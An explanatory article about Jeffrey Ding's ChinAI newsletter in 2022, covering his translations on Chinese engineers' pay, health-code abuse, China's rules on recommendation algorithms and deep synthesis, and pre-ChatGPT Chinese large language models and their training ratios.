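# The ChinAI Newsletter in 2022: chip controls, deep synthesis rules and Chinese large models

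## Jeffrey Ding and how ChinAI worked in 2022

ChinAI is an email newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence into English and comments on it. He began it in 2018 and sends it out most weeks. In 2022, China brought in rules on recommendation algorithms and drew up others on synthetic media, Chinese laboratories trained large language models in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and in October the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Ding's issues from that year also cover what engineers earn, what happens to programmers at 35, and who can turn a bank customer's health code red.

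### How the newsletter began

Ding's family moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three, and his parents made him attend Chinese school for three hours every weekend in an apartment basement. He majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa and went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. In a 2021 McKinsey Global Institute podcast, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled that the new Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford was looking for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. While writing a report for the centre, he came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. Few Western analysts had looked at such texts. He translated sections and emailed them to about ten friends, and the emails grew into ChinAI.

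Ding continued the newsletter because Chinese readers followed English-language AI work more than English-speaking readers followed Chinese work. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quoted his observation that most Chinese researchers can read English, while most English-speaking researchers cannot read Chinese. *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (Ding, 2019) noted that Chinese technology media also translate and analyse big English-language developments within a day or two. On the podcast he called this asymmetry "the whole bet behind the newsletter" and said that he would have no use once it was gone. He thought the gap was closing a little because other groups had begun to translate Chinese documents, though far less was translated from Chinese into English than the other way round.

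Ding spent the first half of 2022 as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. He still signed a June issue with that title, but his Stanford profile already listed him as an incoming assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. By early 2023, a biography on file with the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed the professorship as his current job, so he moved in the second half of 2022.

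### What subscribers received

A typical issue has four parts. Ding first explains who published a Chinese article and why he chose it. He then gives his takeaways, with long quotations, and links to his full English translation. He ends with four recommended links under the heading "Four to Forward". Some issues differ, such as #173, on Baidu's language datasets, which has takeaways and open questions but no link to a full translation.

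All ChinAI readers get the same content, whether or not they pay. Since 2020 they have been able to make voluntary payments, as readers of *The Guardian* and Wikipedia can, and part of the money compensates outside contributors. In issue #184, which marked the fourth anniversary, ChinAI had just passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom a little over 180 paid. The total had been about 8,500 in 2021 and was above 12,000 by early 2023. Ding described ChinAI in #184 as "slow news" on unsexy topics that by design do not attract a mass readership. He was still asking for the same voluntary support in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, issue #365 of July 2026.

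### The AI salary myth

ChinAI issue #172, *Debunking AI Salary Myths*, from early 2022, is an example of the format. The recruitment firm Dice had reported that US salaries for engineers in machine learning and related fields fell between 2020 and 2021, after three years of record highs. Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology outlet, published an article on whether the same was happening in China, and Ding translated it.

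Lagou, a Chinese recruitment platform, estimated a shortage of 1.7 million algorithm engineers, and its index of demand for AI talent rose by 103% in 2021. But headhunters told Huxiu that while pay was still climbing steeply in autonomous driving, it had levelled off or begun to fall in voice and text recognition. The article attributed the weaker pay to a growing supply of talent. First- and second-tier universities had set up AI laboratories, vocational colleges had opened AI courses, companies had partnered with universities, and even cram schools for children taught the subject.

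Both sets of evidence can be right, since a national shortage is compatible with a surplus in one specialism, but they are not equally strong. A recruitment platform has an interest in talk of scarcity, and an index that doubles shows that demand grew, not how many posts stayed empty. The headhunters were closer to actual job offers, but they gave impressions of each subfield and no wage series. The article establishes only that "AI talent" was too broad a category by 2022 for a single shortage figure to mean much.

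In 2016, investors told Huxiu that the top Chinese computer vision startups were offering experts 3 million RMB a year. The writer expected such pay to become rarer and named semiconductor engineers as the next group in demand, with employers scrambling "for even fresh graduates of second-rate universities". The prediction came months before the US chip controls of October.

### Programmers at 35 and red health codes

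The main article of #184 hardly mentions AI. It comes from Caijing ELaw, an internet governance publication attached to the business magazine *Caijing*, and opens with Yang Xi, a 38-year-old programmer whose short video about his negotiated resignation from a large internet company went viral. Colleagues tease programmers nearing 40 that it is time to drive for Didi or make deliveries for Meituan. Older staff write more refined code, but they have families, cannot keep up the overtime and learn new tools more slowly. Ran Tao, a former head of global recruitment at Huawei, also noted that few mid-level staff can move up to senior posts.

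Xia Bingqing, an associate professor at East China Normal University, offered a different explanation based on fieldwork. She argued that as a few companies came to dominate the industry, the work inside them became standardised and repetitive. The Chinese term for a big technology company, 大厂, also means "big factory". Yang described his own job as the manual work of "moving bricks", and much of his income came from investments and side jobs, including driving passengers on his commute. The career site Maimai reported that more than 40% of employees over 35 who left large technology companies chose promising smaller firms, and that 38.2% started their own businesses. The interviews were less encouraging than those figures, and many of the people counted as starting a business may be driving for Didi. Xia added that the civil service also turns away applicants over 35, but the internet industry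 gets more attention.

Health codes, the colour-coded QR codes that Chinese cities introduced against COVID-19 from February 2020, affected far more people. Zhao (2022) explained in *China's Health Code* that green let the holder move about, yellow meant seven days of quarantine at home and red meant fourteen, with local variations. In June 2022 hundreds of customers of regional banks in Henan travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand access to their frozen deposits, and their codes turned red as they tried to enter stations and hotels.

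English-language media covered the scandal, and that month ChinAI added a translation of an inquiry by a privacy reporting team at *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Chinese newspaper. The team first called the provincial health commission, which said the provincial big data office was responsible. That office said that cities assigned the codes locally, and the reporters could not get through to the city's office. Ding commented that the story revealed "bureaucratic confusion under the veneer of seamless big data integration". In the article, Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, called such interference "a simple and crude abuse of administrative power" and warned against a "social stability maintenance code". Xu Ke, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, compared the codes to a medicine that becomes a poison if the patient takes it for too long.

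*State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes*, from the English-language China newsletter Pekingnology, described state outlets as strong critics of the same episode. The lawyers' criticism was not dissent that had slipped past the censors, because it targeted local officials whom the central press was also attacking. The translation is therefore good evidence of how Chinese lawyers argued about administrative power, but weaker evidence of how far they could have taken their criticism.

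Ding returned to the subject on November 14, 2022, in issue #203, "A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan". The issue also recommended a study of China's AI workforce by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to the center's news listing, *ChinAI #203* (2022).

### Why diffusion matters to Ding

These subjects fit Ding's academic work, which asks how technological revolutions shift economic power between countries. In a January 2022 talk at Stanford HAI, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Jeffrey Ding* (2022), he argued that the decisive factor is how widely an economy adopts a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, finds uses in most industries and works together with other inventions. On this view, the country that invents the technology first may not gain the most from it. The standard account holds instead that a country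 rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries, or "leading sectors".

Ding's favourite example of why this takes decades is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. Later they powered machines in groups. The large gains in productivity came only when each machine had its own motor, which required a new factory layout and new skills. Ding therefore considers education systems and technical associations that widen the base of ordinary engineers very important.

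Ding rests the argument on three historical cases, which he later developed in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because its associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries and overtook Britain. In the third case, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and further through the American economy, and Japan never took the lead.

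Japan is the most important case because the two theories predict different outcomes there. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen singled out Japan as strong support for the diffusion account. David Kang, another participant, argued that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, but that China is. If he is right about Japan, its failure to catch up needs no special explanation and is weaker evidence for the diffusion account than Ding supposes.

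Daniel Drezner objected that the theory works only in hindsight. It offers little guidance unless an analyst can tell beforehand which technologies are general-purpose, and AI might turn out to matter less than green energy. He also found the book "devoid of politics" because it barely discusses who loses from diffusion and might block it. Wei and Solingen wanted the right institutions specified in advance, and asked whether dependence on foreign technology could hold a country back however good its schools are. That last question is the most serious one for China, and the chip controls would test it.

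Ding's claims about Britain's rise are narrower than some of his readers assume. In a podcast interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said the book examines how technology brought about that rise, if technology did drive it, and does not try to explain everything about it. He is more definite about the present rivalry, judging the United States better placed than China to build the skills AI requires. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarised his finding that China does much worse at diffusion than mainstream narratives suggest.

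Under this theory, an article on engineers' pay is evidence about national power. The vocational courses and second-tier university laboratories in #172 provide the kind of broad training that matters in the theory, so the article gives some reason to expect China's weakness in skills to shrink. An older article by the same Huxiu writer, also a favourite of Ding's, was about knives. Leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with as little as 0.2% or 0.3% for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland, and computer vision could help find the flaws.

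### Translation as evidence

In *ChinAI Newsletter*, the description that accompanies the audio edition, Ding bets that the people with the most insight on many of these questions are Chinese people writing in Chinese. The best support for that bet comes from the newsletter's first year. Western news outlets were running headlines that China's technology giants spent more on AI than Silicon Valley. Ding translated an essay by Li Guofei, a well-regarded investment writer who had interviewed Tencent insiders. They described customer data scattered among departments that treated it as private property. The team behind advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, could not see the WeChat team's data. A reporter working from spending figures would have missed this, though it is only one essay about one company in the late 2010s.

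The first weakness is in how material was selected. Ding concluded in 2019 that Western observers "consistently overinflate Chinese AI capabilities", and in June 2022 he made the same criticism of the US national security community. He may well have been right, but subscribers who relied on ChinAI would have seen a steady supply of evidence for his view that he had chosen himself. Outside contributors reduce this problem somewhat, as do the later round-up issues, such as *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, which list several articles and draw comments from readers on which ones interest them.

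The supply of articles is also skewed. Ding told Costigan (2020), in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*, that about half of what he translated came from new science and technology media that publish mostly on WeChat, about ten of which have AI as a main subject. These outlets compete for clicks in a country where, he said, "censorship reigns". A translator can pass on only what editors were willing to print, so when a concern is missing, readers abroad cannot easily tell whether Chinese writers didn't share it or weren't allowed to express it.

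Small errors in wording can also do damage. A later ChinAI issue, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, featured a professional translator's example. An English abstract said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly, but a Chinese reader, and then two machine translators, took this to mean that such evidence did exist. Similar slips are possible in any quick weekly translation, and Ding is modest about his own, which he compared to soup noodles from a hole-in-the-wall shop. For a figure or a legal term, the link to the Chinese original is worth following.

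In issue #184, Ding celebrated reaching 10,000 readers, but in the same paragraph he wrote that newsletters "dominated by a singular (often male) voice can be detrimental" if they grow too big. He wanted a more diverse set of perspectives on Chinese AI, and he admitted that he did not yet have a simple answer to what a newsletter is for.

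## China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

On December 31, 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued rules on companies' recommendation algorithms together with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. The rules took effect on March 1, 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, followed within the year. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), China's regulation of AI goes back to the recommendation rules, and recommendation algorithms get little attention in international discussions of AI governance even though they are used everywhere.

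### What the recommendation rules require

Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, covers algorithms that personalise, rank, filter or generate information, and also those that dispatch workers. The rules therefore apply to video apps, search engines and food delivery platforms as well as news feeds.

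Under Article 17, a company must either offer users recommendations that do not target their personal characteristics or give them a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must immediately stop providing them. Users can also delete the tags the company uses to target them.

Article 21 deals with what Chinese consumers call 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". A shop or travel site charges an existing customer more because past purchases suggest that the customer will pay. The article bars "unreasonably differentiated treatment" on price and other terms, but does not define "unreasonably". Article 20 protects workers managed by algorithms. Platforms must safeguard their pay and rest, and improve the systems that allocate jobs, calculate pay and set working time. The dangerous conditions of food delivery drivers had become a public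 issue. In *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, Sheehan and Du (2022) recommended the episode to foreign experts as a case study in what shapes Beijing's oversight of new technology.

Much of the remaining text concerns what people see. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations". Article 11 requires them to display content that fits those values prominently on front pages, in hot search lists and in pop-up windows, and to keep a mechanism for manual intervention. News services need a permit and may carry news only from state-approved outlets (Article 13). Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate rankings or hot searches to influence public opinion. Under Articles 11 and 14, companies can therefore still adjust hot search lists, but only to favour content that fits official values.

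The CAC had published a draft in August 2021. The final version added the permit for news, measures to help protect older users from fraud, and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. It also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", one of the draft's clearest protections for individuals.

The fines are small. A company that offers no off switch first gets a warning and a deadline. If it refuses to comply, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $16,000 at the time). For a large video platform, the suspension would hurt far more than the fine. The articles on gig workers, pricing and mainstream values carry no penalty of their own, so regulators have to find one in other laws.

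### The algorithm registry

Article 24 also requires companies whose services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to register their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The rules define neither phrase. If the paperwork is complete, the CAC has thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. Formally, registration is a notification after launch rather than a licence. The online registration system opened on the day the rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

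The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022, and international news outlets reported that Chinese technology giants had handed over details of their prized algorithms. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* examined each field in the registry's user manual and found the requested information more mundane than those reports suggested. A company first describes itself and its product, including the number of monthly users and whether they must register under their real names. It then gives the algorithm's type, version and launch date, a description of up to 200 characters, and whether the inputs include biometric or identity data. It also uploads a security assessment of the algorithm. The manual has headings for the algorithm's strategy and its risks, but does not show what companies must enter there.

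In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) reported further details from the same manual. They noted that companies are asked for the name and source of every training dataset, whether open-source or in-house, and considered this a significant new disclosure. Pekingnology read the section on training data as optional. If that is right, a company can leave blank the part of the form most informative to a regulator. According to both accounts, the form does not cover source code, and Sheehan and Du found no sign that the government gained direct access to the algorithms.

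The public sees much less, usually a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter, described its hot search list as the sum of a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remarked that an outsider could have guessed this. The formula also has no term for the mainstream content that Article 11 requires in hot searches. The filing for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, gives a little more detail. It lists "intervention" among the steps between predicting what a user will like and showing it, and describes an "interest exploration" mechanism that adds unfamiliar categories and a random item to each batch.

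### Chinese reactions and the 2022 campaign

Caijing E-Law, the source of the article on programmers at 35 and, according to ChinAI #184, one of Ding's favourite WeChat accounts, ran two commentaries on the rules by legal scholars. In "Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage", translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, Wang Ying of Renmin University argued that laws on algorithms should start from the harm algorithms do, including labelling, manipulation and discrimination. "Standardizing Platform Recommendations: It's Not That Simple" (CSIS's English title), by the head of a competition law centre at Nankai University, used a lawsuit between the video site iQIYI and ByteDance, Douyin's parent company, to show how hard the legal questions were.

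The most practical criticism came from Xiong Jie, an IT professional writing for the news site Guancha the day after the rules took effect. His essay, which CSIS published in English as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, welcomed the rules as a world first. Xiong supported their content aims, including the spread of "positive energy", and doubted only that regulators could enforce the rules.

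Article 8 requires companies to audit their algorithms regularly, but Xiong pointed out that compliance is hard to check. A single illegal post shows that content screening failed, whereas the effects of a recommendation system appear only in statistics covering many users over a long time. The difficulty also depends on the type of model. An auditor can read the weight that a linear regression gives each piece of information about a user, but a deep neural network passes the same information through many layers of calculation, and the values in between often correspond to nothing in the real world. Xiong hoped the rules would push companies towards models they could explain.

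He also tested the switches for turning off recommendations, which took him some time to find even though he knew what to look for. After he turned off recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, its "Select" page showed him at most three new items a day, along with old answers and duplicates. Nothing from the site's popular Hot List appeared. He suspected that Zhihu was thinning out the page to make users turn recommendations back on. This was one person's rough count, but a lack of material doesn't easily explain why the Hot List items were missing.

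Other reports also found that companies had complied without making the switch easy to use. TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022) reported that Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all offered one by mid-March. Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close "Personalize Recommendations"* added that most apps placed it deep in their settings. Xiong proposed reversing the default, so that a company would need a user's express permission before personalising anything.

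The CAC announced an enforcement campaign that month. Simmons & Simmons' *A further move in AI regulation* (2022) listed the targets as discriminatory treatment and "information cocoons", feeds that show people only what they already like. The campaign began on April 8 and was due to last until December. Jing Daily (2022) reported that officials would inspect large platforms on site and urge them to keep their algorithms to "mainstream values".

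Inspections could partly address Xiong's concern about audits if the inspectors understood the algorithms. Sheehan and Du cited a report of a meeting where ByteDance staff "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The filings published that August show what companies chose to register but don't include inspectors' findings.

### From face-swapping to deep synthesis

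Face-swapping had been popular in China for several years before the CAC drafted rules on it. *First Appearance of AI Face-Swapping in Chinese Web Series* (Li and Xu, 2020), which Ding translated for ChinAI, described the app Zao, which put a user's face into film scenes from a single photograph. Its privacy agreement gave the company the right to use the photographs. A video that put the actress Yang Mi into an old Hong Kong drama drew an estimated 240 million views before the authorities removed it. Sellers offered pornographic face-swaps of Chinese stars at 30 yuan for 46 videos. The CAC had already proposed in its 2019 draft rules on data security that companies mark automatically generated posts and news as "synthesized".

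The CAC released its draft rules on deep synthesis on January 28, 2022 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology*, 2023), and adopted the final text on November 3. The industry and public security ministries joined it in issuing the rules, as they had with the recommendation rules, and the heads of all three bodies signed them on November 25. The CAC published the rules on December 11, and they took effect on January 10, 2023.

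The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) define "in-depth synthesis" much more broadly than the English word "deepfake". Article 23 includes music, image restoration, digital characters and question-and-answer dialogue, so the definition already covered chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the provisions were signed.

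### A face-swap app under the rules

Suppose a company offers an app that puts a user's face into a film clip, and licenses the face-swapping model from another firm. The rules call the company a "service provider" and the other firm a "technical supporter". The rules divide the work between the two firms as follows.

| Duty | Who bears it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Check the user's identity, for instance by phone or ID number | App company | 9 |
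| Review uploads and finished videos | App company | 10 |
| Check the app's security assessment and filing | App store | 13 |
| Prompt the user to notify the person whose face is edited and obtain separate consent | App company and model supplier | 14 |
| Notify that person and obtain the consent | User | 14 |
| Assess the security of the face-editing tool, or hire a professional body to do so | App company and model supplier | 15 |
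| Add a mark that does not interfere with use, and keep logs | App company | 16 |
| Add a prominent visible label | App company | 17 |
| Leave both marks in place | Everyone | 18 |
| Register the algorithm and display the filing number | App company and model supplier, if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people | 19 |

Consent is the weakest of these protections. Article 14 only requires the company to prompt the user, and a dishonest user can ignore the prompt. A face-swap also alters two people's appearance, and Article 14 does not make clear whether both must agree. This question had already come up with the web drama *Love of Thousand Years*, the subject of Li and Xu's article. Liu Lu had the most reason to object, because the producer replaced her face with another actress's after she had lost her contract and reportedly been blacklisted.

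The visible label warns viewers, and Article 17 requires it for face replacement because such videos can mislead the public. The mark under Article 16, which can be a hidden watermark, helps trace a video back to the service that made it. A user who crops out the label breaks Article 18. If the clip then reaches a video platform and the platform notices that the label is missing, Article 9 of the recommendation rules requires it to label the clip before it spreads further.

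Whether this app must register depends on the same undefined phrases as in the recommendation rules. An app with a public feed seems clearly covered, but one that only saves clips to the user's phone does not. The deep synthesis rules set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. But Article 21 lets the authorities order a company to stop registering new users if they find a significant security risk.

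### User protection or information control

Sara Bundtzen of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, read the recommendation rules as a way to tighten control of online speech. *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* (Bundtzen, 2022) accused China of "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance". Chinese officials were open about this side of the rules. The CAC's own explanation, which Pekingnology translated, listed "ideological security" among the things that badly used algorithms threaten, along with social fairness and the rights of internet users.

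The registry is the best evidence for Bundtzen's reading. A company has to file because its service can influence public opinion, regardless of how much it overcharges customers or overworks drivers. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in March 2022, explained that these services get special obligations "because they involve national security risks". The CAC seems to have applied the test broadly, since the early filings included algorithms for food delivery.

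The rules also protected users, but only from companies, not from the state. The off switches appeared within weeks. The articles on pay and pricing addressed complaints unrelated to politics, and delivery drivers gained a claim against their platforms. In *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers, 2021), an interviewer asked the China law scholar Rogier Creemers whether the 2021 draft restricted the government's own use of algorithms, such as facial recognition. He answered, "Not in these regulations". The Henan depositors, for example, gained no claim against the officials who changed their health codes. Creemers thought the party wanted a legal basis for its control of the media and more discipline within the bureaucracy, but he also saw some populism in the rules. That combination fits the text better than control or populism alone.

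### From 2023 to 2026

Regulators built on both sets of rules when generative AI spread. China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a guide by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, traces the filing requirement in both measures to the 2022 recommendation rules. The labelling rules also develop the two marks of the deep synthesis rules, requiring both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. An April 2026 article in the state newspaper China Daily predictably praised this approach, but accurately described it as "small, fast and targeted", with each measure building on earlier ones.

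Four years after the protections for workers and consumers in Articles 20 and 21 took effect, the CAC was still working out which algorithms food delivery and other life services platforms should not use. On February 3, 2026, it called in a large group of internet platforms and demanded that they proceed with a trial "negative list" of such algorithms, according to the research firm Trivium China.

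## Chinese large models before ChatGPT

A large model (大模型 in Chinese) is a neural network with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer trains it once on broad data and then adapts it to many tasks. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and by the end of 2021 several Chinese laboratories had announced bigger ones. English-language coverage often treated their size as a measure of China's progress in AI.

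### The main models

Huawei and Peng Cheng Lab, a government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, presented PanGu-α in April 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit sponsored by the science ministry and the city of Beijing, announced Wu Dao 2.0 that summer, and Baidu followed with ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December. Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI trained GLM-130B between May and July 2022. The table gives training data in bytes or in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The access column relies mostly on *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), for which Ding and Xiao applied to use several models.

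| Model | Builder | Parameters | Training data | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | 1.75 trillion, sparse | No full account; BAAI's own corpus held 2.3 TB of Chinese and 300 GB of English text | BAAI's Wu Dao platform |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | 207 billion | 1.1 TB of Chinese text | None at release |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | Plain text and knowledge graphs | Baidu's Wenxin platform, for the ERNIE series |
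| GLM-130B | Tsinghua, Zhipu.AI | 130 billion | 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English | Download on application |

The entry on access to Wu Dao 2.0 needs qualifying because Ding said in a 2023 Asterisk interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that the model had no paper and no public interface. The entry and Ding's statement can both be true if the platform offered only smaller models from the same family.

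GLM-130B is by far the best documented of the four. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) published the code, the training logs and an account of what went wrong. They chose 130 billion parameters because a model that size fits on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, and they then compressed it to run on four consumer graphics cards. More than 30 preliminary trials failed. Training usually collapsed a few steps after the gradient (the size of the training correction) jumped at the layer that turns tokens into numbers. Scaling that gradient down to a tenth prevented most of the collapses. The finished model did slightly better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects. On seven Chinese datasets, it beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan by 24% with half as many parameters.

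### Why parameter counts misled

Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, a comparison its creators made themselves, according to Tsinghua University. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, or "experts", and a small gate sends each input to only a few of them. The parameter count includes every expert, although most are inactive for any given input. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the server maker Inspur's 245-billion-parameter model, classed Wu Dao as this type and put the experts in such models at up to 10 billion parameters each. GPT-3 is "dense", so it uses all 175 billion parameters on every input.

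Sparse models therefore take far less computing power to enlarge. Alibaba trained M6-10T, with 10 trillion parameters, on 512 Nvidia chips in ten days, while Wu and colleagues put GPT-3's cluster at 10,000 chips. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), who had just built a dense model, wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that, as far as they knew, no sparse model had yet outperformed dense ones.

Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models, though press reports credited one model with everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. The series included a language model, a model linking images and text, the image generator CogView, and M6, which Alibaba had developed with Tsinghua.

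### Tokens per parameter

Size is a fairer basis for comparing dense models, but it leaves out how much text they learned from. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the formula

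$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model. Extra parameters shrink only the second term, so a huge model trained on little text still has a large third term. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training text. The best policy was to increase both in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

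Dividing tokens by parameters gives these ratios.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 or 409 billion | 0.2 or 2.0 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

PanGu-α has two figures for training tokens because the evidence conflicts. Ding and Xiao wrote that Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives a schedule of 130,000 steps with 2,048 text sequences each and another 130,000 with 1,024. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that comes to 409 billion tokens. The paper's count of passes through each data source adds up to about 320 billion. But Ding and Xiao put the training compute at 796 petaflop/s-days, under a quarter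 of GPT-3's, which by the 6ND rule is enough for only about 55 billion tokens. Huawei may have published a plan that it then cut short. By either figure, PanGu-α received a tenth or less of the recommended text, and its developers called it under-trained because the loss was still falling when they stopped.

The Tsinghua team knew the DeepMind result and tried to train on as many tokens as possible. It could use 96 servers, each with eight A100 chips, for 60 days. At the same speed, training on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken more than a year.

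Western laboratories had also trained large models on relatively little text. Gopher was trained on about 1.1 tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model on only 0.5. Baidu had trained one model well above Chinchilla's ratio before DeepMind published it. Titan's 10-billion-parameter predecessor, described in *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), was trained on 375 billion tokens, or about 37 per parameter.

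*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget and takes nothing else into account. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because each answer then costs less. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 200 per parameter.

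### Baidu's datasets and leaderboards

Test results measure a model's ability more directly than parameter or token counts do, but Chinese laboratories needed tests in Chinese. In early 2022, ChinAI #173 covered an update from Baidu on Qianyan ("A Thousand Words"), an open-source dataset project that the company had launched in 2020 with two Chinese computing societies. The project's website, LUGE (Language Understanding and Generation Evaluation), collects the datasets, leaderboards and competitions. Fourteen other organisations had helped build the datasets, including Tsinghua, the delivery company Meituan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

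Baidu had promised 100 datasets in three years and had 36. Downloads rose 134% between the first and third quarters of 2021, faster than the supply of datasets. Universities and research institutes submitted 57% of the entries to LUGE's evaluations, and companies submitted 21%.

The update cited a December 2021 speech by Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. The project planned three upgrades to suit large models. These would test whether one model could handle several tasks at once, whether its answers were robust, interpretable and factually consistent, and whether it could understand language combined with sound and video.

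Ding asked how effective the project had been, given the shortfall, and whether it could serve Baidu's interests at the expense of other Chinese researchers. He doesn't answer the second question in the issue, but the worry is reasonable. A company that chooses the tests can steer a whole field towards problems its own products need solved, and academics were doing most of the work on them. Ding also wondered whether the upgrade on trustworthiness would touch on ethics, which many observers thought Chinese language researchers paid too little attention to.

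### The plagiarised roadmap

Besides building models, BAAI contributed to *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a survey of the whole field submitted on March 26. The paper is about 200 pages long and covers 16 topics, from training data and computing systems to governance and protein research. Its roughly 100 authors came from BAAI, leading universities and companies such as Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance.

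In issue 290 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2022) thought the paper's content resembled an earlier Stanford survey and read the paper as a statement of intent. Many of its authors had already built very large models. Because BAAI was connected to the government and the universities, Clark expected any models it built to spread more evenly through China's AI ecosystem than those of private Western laboratories.

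Three days later, on April 8, Carlini (2022), in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, showed that the survey had copied from at least a dozen papers. One was his own, on removing duplicated text from training data. After one of his co-authors noticed familiar sentences in the survey, Carlini, a researcher at Google Brain, used the tools from that paper to compare the survey with nearly all papers accepted at the main machine learning conferences. To exclude stock phrases, he looked for runs of at least ten words that the survey shared with exactly one earlier paper, then reviewed the worst matches by hand. The comparison left out preprints, so he may have missed some copying.

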